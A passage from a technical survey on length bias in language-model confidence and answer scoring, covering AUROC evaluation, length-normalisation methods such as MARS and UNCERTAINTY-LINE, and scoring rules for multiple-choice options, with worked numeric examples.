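A measure can still be useful if its AUROC is lower at matched length. If long answers really are wrong more often, a system that decides when to abstain should take length into account. The ordinary AUROC shows how well the measure works on a particular mix of questions, and the matched AUROC shows how much it adds beyond a token count. The matched AUROC is probably the better guide to a new task, where length may predict errors less well.

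#### Separating within-question and across-question results

An ordinary AUROC barely measures how well a confidence measure chooses among answers to the same question. Suppose a test has 500 questions with eight answers each, four right and four wrong. Of the 4 million pairs of a right and a wrong answer, only 8,000, or 0.2%, come from the same question. A measure could rank all 8,000 the wrong way round and lose at most 0.002 of AUROC. A test with only one answer per question has no such pairs.

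For best-of-N selection, researchers should instead compute the AUROC within each question and average the results. This excludes questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, since no choice among their answers could change the outcome. Researchers should evaluate the length-only baseline the same way.

A good AUROC also does not guarantee better decisions. Althoubi used confidence signals, including length, to weight the votes of eight sampled answers. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain majority vote, even though length predicted errors well on open-ended mathematics. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so weighting could have improved few of the results.

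## Correcting a score for length

The simplest corrections divide a summed score by a function of length. Others give important tokens more weight, subtract the trend that length produces in a sample of answers, or compare each answer only with others of the same length. Each correction assumes something about how the scores of equally good answers change with length, and adds a new bias where that assumption is wrong.

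### Dividing by length or a power of it

The sum favours short answers and the mean usually favours long ones, so an obvious compromise is to divide the summed log-probability by n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives the sum, and setting it to 1 gives the mean. The best-known version comes from machine translation. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, divide the sum S by a length penalty:

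score = S / lp(n), where lp(n) = ((5 + n) / 6)^α

The penalty is 1 for a one-token output and grows slowly at first. With α = 1, going from one token to two raises the penalty by a sixth, whereas a divisor of n would double.

This correction is enough to prevent many empty translations. At the average log-probability per token that Shi and colleagues measured, a 23-token translation has a total log-probability of −9.2, slightly worse than the empty translation's −8.94. With α at 0.6, the 23-token translation scores −3.65, while the empty one stays at −8.94 because it consists of a single end token.

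The choice of α can also decide which of two reasonable answers wins. These are the scores of the hypothetical answers A and B from the first section, which have three and ten tokens:

| α | Answer A | Answer B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.02 | −1.64 | A |
| 0.6 | −0.86 | −0.95 | A |
| 1 | −0.77 | −0.66 | B |

The order of the two answers switches at an α of about 0.75. Nothing in the answers indicates which α is right, so developers have to tune it on examples of known quality.

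No single α removes the bias for every answer, either. Take the four answers from the dilution example, which each contain ten hard tokens at 1.5 nats and are otherwise made up of easy tokens at 0.1:

| Tokens in the answer | Summed cost | Cost divided by n^0.6 | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 1.82 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 24 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 34 | 1.42 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 64 | 1.54 | 0.128 |

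The sum and the mean both vary by a factor of about three, while the compromise varies by a factor of only 1.3. But the compromise favours answers of medium length, with its lowest value at 210 tokens. With twenty hard tokens instead of ten, its lowest value would be at 420. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens, which is common for fixed answer options, changes the unit of length but has the same limitation.

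The divisor can matter a great deal when the score is a training reward. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, reward a model for drops in token entropy during its reasoning. They add up the drops and divide the total by a function of the reasoning length T. The table shows what happened to a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks:

| Divisor | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
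|---|---|---|
| T | 48.6% | 2,063 |
| √T | 53.3% | 3,314 |
| ln(T + 1) | 68.4% | 5,450 |
| No training | 63.0% | 6,818 |

Dividing by T left the model less accurate than it was before training. Jiang and colleagues argue that this penalises hard problems that need long reasoning. Dividing by log T instead corrects very little. If the drops per token stay the same, a 10,000-token trace still scores 7.5 times as high as a 1,000-token one. A second phase of training has to keep the answers short. The weak correction worked best here because long reasoning was often useful, but that may not be true when the score only has to rank finished answers.

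### Why a normalised score is not a probability

Malinin and Gales apply the same division to the entropy over whole answers. They replace the probability of each answer with P(y | x)^(1/n), the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The entropy is then estimated from B sampled answers:

length-normalised entropy ≈ −(1/B) × Σ ln P(y_b | x) / n_b

This is the average, over the samples, of the mean negative log-probability.

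Bakman and colleagues point out that the normalised scores do not form a probability distribution. A ten-token answer with two equally likely choices at each position has 1,024 possible versions, each with a probability of about 0.001, and these probabilities add up to 1. The geometric mean of the token probabilities in each version is 0.5, so the normalised scores add up to 512.

A geometric mean of 0.9 does not mean that the model had a 90% chance of giving the answer, let alone that the answer has a 90% chance of being right. Normalised scores of paraphrases also cannot be meaningfully added. In the example from Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, so their shared meaning has a probability of 0.9. If "Paris" has one token and "It's Paris" has three, the normalised scores are 0.5 and 0.74, and their total is 1.24.

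Dividing every score by the total over all possible answers would restore a proper distribution, but in practice nobody can compute that total. Bakman and colleagues treat it as one constant for all questions and answers, in which case dividing by it would not change the ranking. The normalised scores are therefore useful for ranking but have no meaning as probabilities.

### Giving important tokens more weight

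A plain average gives every token a weight of 1/n. In the answer "Mars is known as the Red Planet", most of the tokens repeat the question, and only "Mars" answers it. MARS gives the tokens unequal weights:

MARS score = Σ wₜℓₜ, where wₜ = 1/(2n) + uₜ/2

The importance uₜ is between 0 and 1 and adds up to 1 over the answer. The score is therefore halfway between the ordinary mean log-probability and a mean weighted by importance. (The published formula multiplies weighted probabilities, and this is its logarithm.)

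To measure importance, Bakman and colleagues remove one phrase at a time from the answer. A small model that grades answers then estimates whether the shortened answer still agrees with the full one. A phrase counts as more important if removing it reduces the agreement more. A final step amplifies the differences, so a phrase whose raw importance is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. Grading every phrase separately would be slow, so they trained a 110-million-parameter model to find the phrases and their weights in one pass. This adds about 1.5% to the computation needed to run a 7-billion-parameter model.

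MARS can greatly reduce dilution when the importance weights are right. Suppose "Mars" is a single token with a negative log-probability of 1.5 nats and all the importance weight, while every other token has a negative log-probability of 0.1 nats. If the answer grows from 8 tokens to 20, the ordinary mean falls by 38%, from 0.28 to 0.17 nats. The MARS average falls by only 6%, from 0.89 to 0.84 nats, because the ordinary mean contributes only half of its weighting.

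Replacing the geometric mean with MARS raised the AUROC by an average of 0.028 across three question-answering datasets and five models. The gain averaged 0.049 on TriviaQA and 0.013 on WebQA. With Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.702 for the geometric mean, 0.725 for MARS with weights for each token, and 0.751 for MARS with weights for whole phrases.

Putting all of a phrase's importance on its most uncertain token did as well as spreading it evenly across the phrase, but putting it all on the least uncertain token reduced the AUROC to 0.699. Once a model has written "Shake", the token "speare" is almost certain to follow, so its probability is little evidence of whether Shakespeare is the right answer.

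MARS helped much less with 415 medical questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.629. Bakman and colleagues suggest this is because medical answers need explanations of several sentences. The sharpened weights may also limit the gain, since an answer with several claims could get most of its score from one phrase. All the tests used English questions with a definite right answer. They measured error detection rather than dependence on length, so the gains may come from something other than correcting for length.

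TokenSAR, a 2024 method by Duan and colleagues, uses only relevance weights. A token's relevance is 1 minus the similarity between the full answer and the answer without that token. Its weight is its relevance divided by the total relevance of all tokens in the answer. Calculating the weights requires a separate comparison for every token.

Vashurin and colleagues found that TokenSAR, which weights tokens by relevance, did not remove length bias. As answers got longer, TokenSAR fell almost exactly as fast as perplexity on summaries and arithmetic problems. With Llama 3.1 8B, it also did no better than perplexity at ranking answers on either task. This may be because removing any single token from a long answer changes the meaning very little. The weights would then be nearly equal, and the score would be close to an ordinary mean.

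#### Averaging over the most uncertain tokens

In *Back to Basics*, Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026) average the log-probability over only the roughly 20% of positions where the model is most uncertain, because they expect the nearly certain tokens to dilute the signal. The method doesn't require judging meaning, and it adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the probabilities.

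Whether it reduces length bias depends on how the number of hard tokens grows. If an answer has k hard tokens, and k is less than 20% of its n tokens, the average cost of the selected tokens is

e + k(c − e) / (0.2n)

where c is the cost of a hard token and e that of an easy one. The part that depends on length is five times as large as in the ordinary mean. For the four answers with ten hard tokens, the selected tokens cost an average of 1.5, 0.8, 0.45 and 0.24 nats, so the longest answer looks more than six times as confident as the shortest. The ordinary mean differs by a factor of three.

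If hard tokens make up at least 20% of every answer, the score stays at c at any length. But when their share is constant, the ordinary mean doesn't depend on length either. Selecting a fixed number of tokens instead of a fixed share would remove the dilution in the example. In real text, though, the worst ten tokens of a long answer will tend to be worse than those of a short one because there are more to choose from. Li and colleagues use their score in a training signal and measure the accuracy and diversity of the trained models, but these measurements don't show whether the score still depends on length.

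### Subtracting the trend

A more direct approach is to measure how a score changes with length and subtract that change. Vashurin and colleagues do this in UNCERTAINTY-LINE. They first used linear regression to measure the trends on eight translation test sets, one-sentence news summaries (XSum) and grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K). The slopes below are for lengths and scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a slope of 0.5 means uncertainty rises by half its range between the shortest and longest outputs. The translation column gives the range of slopes across three models, and the other columns give the slope for Llama 3.1 8B followed by the slope for Gemma 2 9B.

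| Uncertainty score | Translation | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed negative log-probability | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.14, 0.05 | 0.42, 0.32 |
| Log-perplexity | −0.17 to 0.00 | −0.26, −0.30 | −0.11, −0.10 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.24 to −0.06 | −0.28, −0.32 | −0.10, −0.09 |
| TokenSAR | −0.18 to −0.03 | −0.26, −0.31 | −0.11, −0.10 |
| Entropy over sampled answers | 0.17 to 0.59 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.27, 0.27 |
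| The same, length-normalised | −0.17 to 0.02 | −0.03, −0.04 | 0.10, 0.09 |

Summed uncertainty rises with length in every case, while perplexity and mean token entropy almost always fall. In most cases, length-normalised entropy has a much weaker trend with length than unnormalised entropy.

#### The method and a worked example

The basic version of UNCERTAINTY-LINE has three steps and needs no correct answers:

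1. Collect outputs from the model on the task and record the length n and uncertainty u of each.
2. Fit a straight line, û = an + b, that predicts uncertainty from length.
3. For each new output, use the residual u − û as the corrected score.

Here is a small example with four training translations of 10, 20, 30 and 40 tokens, whose mean costs are 0.50, 0.46, 0.36 and 0.32 nats. The average length is 25 tokens and the average cost 0.41 nats. The slope is the sum of the products of the two deviations, −3.2, divided by the sum of the squared length deviations, 500. This gives −0.0064, and the line is

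û = 0.57 − 0.0064n

Suppose we have two new translations. One has 10 tokens and a mean negative log-probability of 0.48 nats per token. The line predicts 0.506 for that length, so the residual is −0.026. The other has 40 tokens and a mean of 0.36. The line predicts 0.314, so the residual is +0.046. The longer translation has the better raw score, but the correction ranks it below the shorter one, because it is more uncertain than is usual for its length and the shorter one is less uncertain than usual.

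When length carries real information about quality, subtracting the whole trend throws that information away. For such tasks Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, q̂, that predicts quality from length, and subtract it as well:

corrected score = u − û − q̂

Since q̂ measures quality, subtracting it makes an answer look more uncertain when answers of that length tend to be worse. If accuracy in the example were 0.90 − 0.004n, the two corrected scores would be −0.886 and −0.694. The gap between them would grow from 0.072 to 0.192, and all of the increase would come from length.

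The formula adds scores that have different units, so they need to be on comparable scales first. For example, measuring u in bits instead of nats would multiply u − û by 1.44 and leave q̂ unchanged, which would give the quality trend less influence.

#### Gains in the tests

Vashurin and colleagues used the basic version for translation and added the quality trend for summaries and arithmetic. The next table shows the average gain in the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The translation column covers three automatic measures of quality.

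| Uncertainty score | Translation | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed negative log-probability | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| TokenSAR | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The sum, which has the steepest trend, improved the most on translation. Mean token entropy was usually the best score after correction. Its PRR for Llama's translations rose from 0.44 to 0.55, averaged over the eight test sets with COMET as the quality measure.

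The researchers also compared the best uncorrected score with the best corrected one for each combination of model, test set and quality measure. The corrected score was better in 60 of the 72 translation comparisons, equal in four and worse in eight.

The direction of the trends explains the GSM8K results. Accuracy fell with length (slopes of −0.28 for Llama and −0.19 for Gemma), so a good uncertainty score should have risen. The sum already rose, so correcting it barely helped. Perplexity and mean token entropy fell, and correcting them raised Gemma's PRR from 0.25 to 0.36 for perplexity and from 0.29 to 0.40 for entropy. These gains come from both removing a misleading trend and adding a helpful one learned from labelled answers. To measure how well the token probabilities themselves predict errors, a researcher would need to test the two changes separately.

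#### The need for labels

Fitting the quality line takes only a small number of labelled answers. Vashurin and colleagues dropped the shortest and longest 5% of outputs, divided the rest into groups by length, and sampled about equally from each group. With 500 labels, the PRR stayed within 0.01 of the result with the full training set.

Deciding whether a task needs the quality line is harder. The paper treats translation quality as unrelated to length, yet 47 of the 72 quality trends it reports for translation are statistically significant at the 5% level. Most of the slopes are small, but they range from −0.18 to +0.17. Where quality does vary with length, the basic version of the correction removes some real signal.

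Finnish-to-English translation may be an example. Longer translations had higher XComet quality scores for all three models, and correction lowered each model's best PRR, from 0.51 to 0.49, from 0.42 to 0.40 and from 0.45 to 0.42. But this can't be the whole explanation, because longer translations also scored higher on the 2019 Russian-to-English test, where correction raised Llama's best PRR from 0.37 to 0.51.

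### Where a straight line fails

Dilution produces a curve, because the mean cost is e + k(c − e)/n. A straight line through the four answers with ten hard tokens leaves these residuals:

| Tokens in the answer | Mean cost | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | +0.078 |
| 100 | 0.24 | −0.039 |
| 200 | 0.17 | −0.065 |
| 500 | 0.128 | +0.026 |

The shortest answer still looks the most uncertain, and the 200-token answer now looks the most confident. For the sum, the same model gives 14 + 0.1n, which is a straight line, so all four residuals would be zero. Fitting the mean against 1/n instead of n would also make its residuals zero. ASLEC-CASL, the correction for step length described earlier, similarly uses the number of steps divided by the number of tokens.

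Vashurin and colleagues also tried curves with a squared term and with a cubed term. These are the average PRRs for Llama's translations over the eight test sets, judged by COMET:

| Uncertainty score | Uncorrected | Straight line | Squared term | Cubed term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed negative log-probability | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

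The curves helped the sum a little and did not improve the averages, so Vashurin and colleagues conclude that a line is enough. The poor results for the squared term are odd, because a quadratic curve can reproduce a straight line if that fits best. These results do not rule out a curve of a different shape, such as 1/n. In an earlier version of the paper, they warn that a line may be inadequate for dialogue and multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty may rise and fall in phases.

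A fitted line is particularly risky outside the range of lengths it was fitted to. The line in the worked example predicts a negative score for any translation longer than 89 tokens, even though scores can't be negative. At 100 tokens it predicts −0.07, so even a translation that the model was completely certain about, with a score of 0, would have a residual of +0.07 and look more uncertain than either of the two translations above.

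A change of domain causes a similar problem because the slope depends on the task. With Gemma, the perplexity slope was −0.17 on the 2014 Russian-to-English test and about zero on the Finnish one. A correction fitted to the first and applied to the second would create a bias towards short translations. The method requires new unlabelled outputs for each model and task, and new labels too if quality depends on length.

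Subtracting a length trend changes the average score at each length but not the spread. If token log-probabilities are independent with a standard deviation of 1 nat, their sum has a standard deviation of 5 nats at 25 tokens and 20 nats at 400. Even if the average were corrected perfectly, long answers would have most of the best and worst summed scores. The mean log-probability, by contrast, varies more for short answers. Best-of-N selection would therefore tend to pick long answers when using a corrected sum and short answers when using a corrected mean.

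### Comparing texts of equal length

Comparing each text only with others of the same length corrects for both the curve and the spread. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (Kashtan and Kipnis, 2024) uses this idea to find sentences that a person has added or changed in an article by a language model. Human sentences tend to have higher perplexity than the model's, but short sentences also tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, so a single cutoff would wrongly flag many of the model's short sentences.

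They collect a large number of sentences that the model is known to have written and group them by token count. They then compute the log-perplexity of a new sentence S under a second, openly available model, and find how unusual it is for its length:

p(S) = share of the model's sentences with the same length as S whose log-perplexity is at least as high

A small p means the sentence is unusually hard to predict for its length. In an example article about Welsh corgis, one sentence had a log-perplexity of 3.91 bits per token and a p of 0.106. Another had 3.28 bits per token but a p of 0.078, so it was more suspicious despite being easier to predict.

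The same calculation would work as a confidence score. An answer's percentile among reference answers of equal length has the same distribution at every length, as long as the new answers resemble the reference answers. The percentile requires no assumption about how scores change with length. But it removes any real link between length and quality, just as the basic version of UNCERTAINTY-LINE does, and restoring that link would again require labels.

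The main drawback is the amount of data required. Kashtan and Kipnis had only about 100 reference sentences for most lengths when they tested 18 biographies that an editor had altered by hand. With 100 references, p cannot be much below 0.01. Each biography had at least 51 sentences, and after a standard adjustment for testing that many, no single sentence was significant, so they had to combine the evidence from all the sentences in an article. With the better of two scoring models, this flagged 12 of the 18 edited biographies, but also 3 of the 18 originals. Fitting smooth curves across neighbouring lengths can reduce the number of references needed at each length.

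The test did not work for sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, so they left those out. For sentences longer than 50 tokens, they scored only the first 50 because so few sentences of that length were available for comparison. Reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens and rarely have exactly the same length, so comparing them would require ranges of length instead of exact matches. Wide ranges leave some of the bias in place.

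Texts of equal length may still not be comparable. Accuracy in detecting edits differed significantly between topics, and the first sentence of a paragraph tended to have a higher perplexity than later sentences. Kashtan and Kipnis adjusted for length in all their tests, so their results do not show how much the adjustment helped.

### Correcting answers to the same question

Regression and length matching both usually use answers to different questions to estimate how a score changes with length. This suits a system that decides when to abstain, which is the use that UNCERTAINTY-LINE tests with PRR. It can make results worse when the system has to choose among answers to one question, because the relationship between score and length across questions may have the opposite sign to the relationship within each question.

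The four answers from the section on question difficulty show how. A straight line through all of them rises with length and leaves these residuals:

| Question | Tokens | Mean token entropy (nats) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 0.20 | −0.007 |
| Easy | 100 | 0.15 | −0.078 |
| Hard | 400 | 0.50 | +0.149 |
| Hard | 800 | 0.45 | −0.065 |

Before the correction, the longer answer to each question had an entropy 0.05 nats lower than the shorter one. The correction allows for higher entropy in longer answers, so it widens the gap to 0.07 nats for the easy question and 0.21 for the hard one. If the longer answers are no better, the correction has made the length bias worse.

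To avoid this, a developer can sample several answers to each question and subtract the question's average length and average score from each answer's before fitting the line. The slope then reflects only differences among answers to the same question. It should also come from the same model and kind of task as the scores being corrected, since Cheng and colleagues found that even the sign of the relationship can differ between models and tasks.

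## Ranking fixed answer options of unequal length

In many multiple-choice tests, a program scores each option by the log-probability the model gives it after the question, and counts the highest-scoring option as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. Some classifiers work the same way, with labels such as "Sports" or "Business & Finance" as the options.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a popular open-source testing library, scores fixed answer options. The library appends each option to the question and runs the model once over the joined text to get the option's summed log-probability.

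Developers can avoid unequal lengths by listing the options in the prompt under letters and scoring only the letters, but weak models often can't use this format. On a set of science questions, most with four options, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% when the program compared the full text of the options and 26.6%, close to chance, when it compared letters. The stronger Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with full text and 81.3% with letters. Full-text scoring is therefore most useful for small models and for models early in training.

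### Four scoring rules

Let S be the summed log-probability of an option after the question, and S₀ the summed log-probability of the same option without the question, for instance after the word "Answer:" alone. The four common rules are:

| Rule | Score | Name in the Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | S | acc |
| Division by tokens | S / number of tokens | not reported |
| Division by bytes | S / number of bytes | acc_norm |
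| Subtraction | S − S₀ | acc_mutual_info |

The Harness does not divide by token count because the result would depend on how a model splits text. Suppose two models both give "photosynthesis" a log-probability of −3.0 and "light" −1.2. Both treat "light" as a single token, but the first splits "photosynthesis" into two tokens and the second into four. The word then scores −1.5 per token in the first model and −0.75 in the second, so the first selects "light" and the second selects "photosynthesis", although both assign the same probability to each option. Dividing by bytes gives both models the same answer.

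Subtraction measures how much the question raises the probability of an option, but it needs an extra run of the model to compute S₀. By Bayes' rule, S − S₀ ranks the options by how probable each would make the question, ignoring how common the option is in general. That suits a test in which every option is equally likely to be right before anyone reads the question. According to *multiple choice normalization*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the Harness, the developers of GPT-3 divided by the number of tokens on most tasks but used subtraction on three, explaining only that it improved the results.

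### How division overcorrects

Suppose a question asks for a composer, and the options include "Bach", which is one token with probability 0.4, and "Shostakovich", which is three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.99 and 0.99. The last two tokens of "Shostakovich" are nearly certain once the first is given. The probability of the whole name is 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.098, so the model is about four times as likely to write "Bach". But the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.40 for "Bach" and 0.46 for "Shostakovich", so ranking by the geometric mean puts "Shostakovich" first.

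For the subtraction rule, suppose also that the two names have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 without the question:

| Rule | "Bach" | "Shostakovich" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −0.92 | −2.32 | Bach |
| Division by tokens | −0.92 | −0.77 | Shostakovich |
| Division by bytes | −0.23 | −0.19 | Shostakovich |
| Subtraction | 3.00 | 2.28 | Bach |

Dividing by tokens would select the longer name whenever its first token had a probability above 0.065. For a five-token name with equally predictable later tokens, about 0.011 would be enough. Dividing by bytes reverses the choice only if the longer name is more than about 2.5 times as long in bytes, so "Chopin" would still be chosen over "Shostakovich". The subtraction rule depends heavily on S₀. If "Shostakovich" had a probability of 0.001 without the question, its score would be 4.59 and it would be chosen.

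The raw sum is easiest to justify here because each composer has one usual name. When the options are full sentences, much of the sum reflects the choice of wording rather than the meaning, so there is more reason to correct for length.

### When each rule fits

A rule is unbiased if equally good options get equal scores at every length. Suppose an equally good option of n tokens typically costs b + cn nats, where b is the cost of settling on that option at all and c is the cost of writing out each token. The raw sum is then unbiased only if c is zero, and division by tokens only if b is zero. With b = 2 and c = 0.5:

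| Tokens | Typical cost | Cost per token | Cost minus 0.5n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 0.67 | 2 |

When a three-token option competes with a typical one-token option, the raw sum puts the longer one at a disadvantage of 1 nat. Dividing by the number of tokens gives it an advantage of 4 nats, since its total surprisal could be almost 7.5 nats and its average per token would still be lower. For options of 10 and 12 tokens, the raw sum still penalizes the longer one by 1 nat, but division favors it by only 0.4 nats. In general, division introduces a larger bias than it removes when the shorter option has fewer than b/c tokens, which is four in this example. Names and labels are often shorter than such a threshold, while full sentences are usually longer.

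Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, analyses when the raw and length-normalised rules are appropriate, and finds that each rule's bias depends on how option lengths are distributed. On multiple-choice benchmarks, dividing by length often overcorrected and favoured long options.

Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, computes the posterior probability of each option under an explicit prior over answer length. It removes linear effects of length and needs no extra runs of the model. It consistently showed less length bias than the raw and length-normalised rules across benchmarks and different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

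A simple construction shows how a prior can remove a linear effect. If the model's probabilities shrink with length as e^(−cn) for reasons unrelated to correctness, the model in effect has a prior that favours short options. Dividing that factor out and multiplying by a chosen prior π(n) gives

score = S + cn + ln π(n)

With c = 0.5 and a prior that treats all lengths as equally likely, "Bach" scores −0.42 and "Shostakovich" −0.82, so "Bach" is still chosen. A prior that made three-token answers twice as likely as one-token answers would add 0.69 to the longer name's score and put it ahead. The prior is therefore an assumption about the test, and a poor one would bring back a length bias. Reducing length bias does not guarantee higher accuracy, because in some tests the longer options are right more often.

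### Results on benchmarks

No scoring rule is best in every case. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared raw, averaged and prior-corrected scores and reached the conclusion stated in its title. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, found that dividing the raw sum by bytes made little difference when the answers had similar lengths. When the lengths varied slightly, division lowered accuracy for most models, which the benchmark's developers had not expected. Overcorrection would explain this if the answers were short. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, found that dividing by characters often beat dividing by tokens on two common-sense benchmarks, HellaSwag and PIQA, but not for every training method.

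The most systematic comparison comes from Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*. They used 26 models with two billion parameters each, trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. They judged a scoring rule by whether its results rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. They compared pairs of test setups that differed in only one design choice and counted how often each alternative did better.

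Division by characters won 55% of its comparisons, a small advantage that came mostly from separating results more clearly from chance. Subtraction did better at separating models from chance, winning 66% of comparisons, but won only 18% on steady improvement. With three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, subtraction's win rate on separation from chance fell to 17%. These criteria measure how useful a rule is for following a training run, not whether it favours long or short options, so a rule with a constant length bias could still do well on them.

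Subtraction scores, like length-normalised ones, are not the logarithms of true probabilities. Qian and colleagues point out that the exponential of the score can exceed 1. In the composer example, the exponential is 20 for "Bach", because the question made the name 20 times as probable.

*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho et al., 2026) proposes another score that isolates the effect of the question. In its experiments, raw and length-normalised log-probabilities were sensitive to superficial features of the options, while the proposed score stayed stable when the options changed.

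A preference for the shorter option can have causes other than length. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested whether small models prefer the right verb form after a singular or plural subject. For some verbs, the plural is one token ("admire") and the singular is two ("admires"), and the summed score favoured the plural early in training. But the same early preference appeared for verbs whose two forms are both single tokens. They attribute it to frequency, since the plural is also the bare form of the verb and is more common in the training text. Someone comparing only the unequal pairs could easily have attributed the preference to token count.

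### Normalised contextual calibration

Classification labels are short and often contain fixed phrases, so length normalization is especially likely to overcorrect when ranking them. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows this with Llama 3.1 8B on questions from ten equally common categories. With the raw sum of token log-probabilities, the model chose the one-token labels "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens spread the predictions more evenly across label lengths, but the model then chose labels with predictable endings, such as "Business & Finance", too often.

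Their method, normalised contextual calibration (NCC), has two steps. It first takes the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities, as in division by tokens. It then divides this by the same quantity for an input with no content, which shows how much the model favours the label regardless of the text. The baseline is an average over five such inputs: an empty string, a space, "N/A", a mask marker and "Lorem ipsum". With a single content-free input, the logarithm of the NCC score is

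(S − S₀) / n

which is the subtraction rule divided by the number of tokens.

In one illustration, the text to classify is "Best film ever!", and the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* is an extra label alongside "Very positive" and "Very negative". Before NCC was applied, the quotation received 87% of the probability and "Very positive" 12%, because a famous quotation is highly predictable after its first few words, whatever text comes before it. NCC lowered the quotation's share to 10% and raised that of "Very positive" to 56%.

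The main tests used eight classification datasets with five worked examples in the prompt. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 54.2 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Division by tokens | 54.7 | 48.7 | 45.7 |
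| Calibration without division | 15.4 | 14.6 | 15.6 |
| Free generation, then matching to a label | 53.4 | 52.6 | 50.3 |
| NCC | 63.5 | 60.3 | 58.7 |

Dividing by the number of tokens made almost no difference on average. NCC beat the next-best method by 7.7 to 8.8 points on these three models and by 6.9 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Without worked examples, the gains across the five models tested ranged from 6.3 to 10.7 points.

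Calibration without division, in the third row, is essentially the subtraction rule from the Harness. On DBpedia, a dataset with 14 equally common labels, it scored 1.0 with Llama, the score a classifier would get by giving every text the same label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the failure to overcompensation for long labels. For example, if real text makes each label token 0.5 nats more predictable than "N/A" does, a four-token label gains 2 nats and a one-token label only 0.5, whatever the text is about. Dividing by n removes this advantage.

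But dividing by length can also overcorrect and favour the short option. If "Shostakovich" has a probability of 0.001 without the question, the question raises its log-probability by 4.59 nats, compared with 3.00 for "Bach". Nearly all of that increase is likely to come from the first token, but NCC divides the whole increase by three, which leaves 1.53 and puts "Bach" well ahead.

NCC did worst where there was little to correct. On AG News, which has four simple news categories, the five worked examples already showed the model every label, and NCC scored 78.0 with Llama, compared with 83.8 for the raw sum. Its largest gain with Llama was on 20 Newsgroups, where it scored 67.7, compared with 43.3 for the next-best method.

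### Counting choices instead of tokens

Product recommendation has the same problem, with thousands of options. In Li and colleagues' recommendation system, the model can generate only titles from a catalogue. They found that dividing by length shifted the bias from short titles to long ones, and that it could reduce accuracy even when the exponent on n was close to zero.

They attribute this to the catalogue, which leaves few choices late in a title. After the first words, only one or two products may still match, so the model gives the remaining tokens high probabilities. They therefore replace the token count with a measure of how many choices the title required. If the catalogue allows Vₖ tokens at step k, that step counts as log₂ Vₖ, and the effective length is the sum over all steps. A step with 64 possible tokens counts as 6, and a step with only one counts as 0.

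If "Bach" and "Shostakovich" were titles in a catalogue with 64 possible first tokens, and each title's first token determined the rest, both would have an effective length of 6. Their scores would be −0.15 and −0.39, so "Bach" would still rank higher. In an ordinary four-option question where the options all start with different tokens, each option has an effective length of 2, so the method gives the same ranking as the raw sum. The method prevents overcorrection for names and titles, but it would not help a correct option that is a long sentence with many possible wordings.

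On three Amazon datasets and two recommendation systems, the full method improved a standard measure of top-five recommendation quality by 16.82% on average. The method also changes how the model weighs long titles in a customer's history, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the new length measure.

### Marking where an answer ends

The raw sum has another problem when one option is the beginning of another. Suppose the question is "4 × 5 =", the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, and the model gives "2" a probability of 0.90 and then "0" a probability of 0.95. The sum corresponds to a probability of 0.90 for "2" and 0.855 for "20", so "2" ranks first, although the model would nearly always continue to "20". "20" can never rank above "2", because its score is the score of "2" plus the log-probability of "0", which is never positive.

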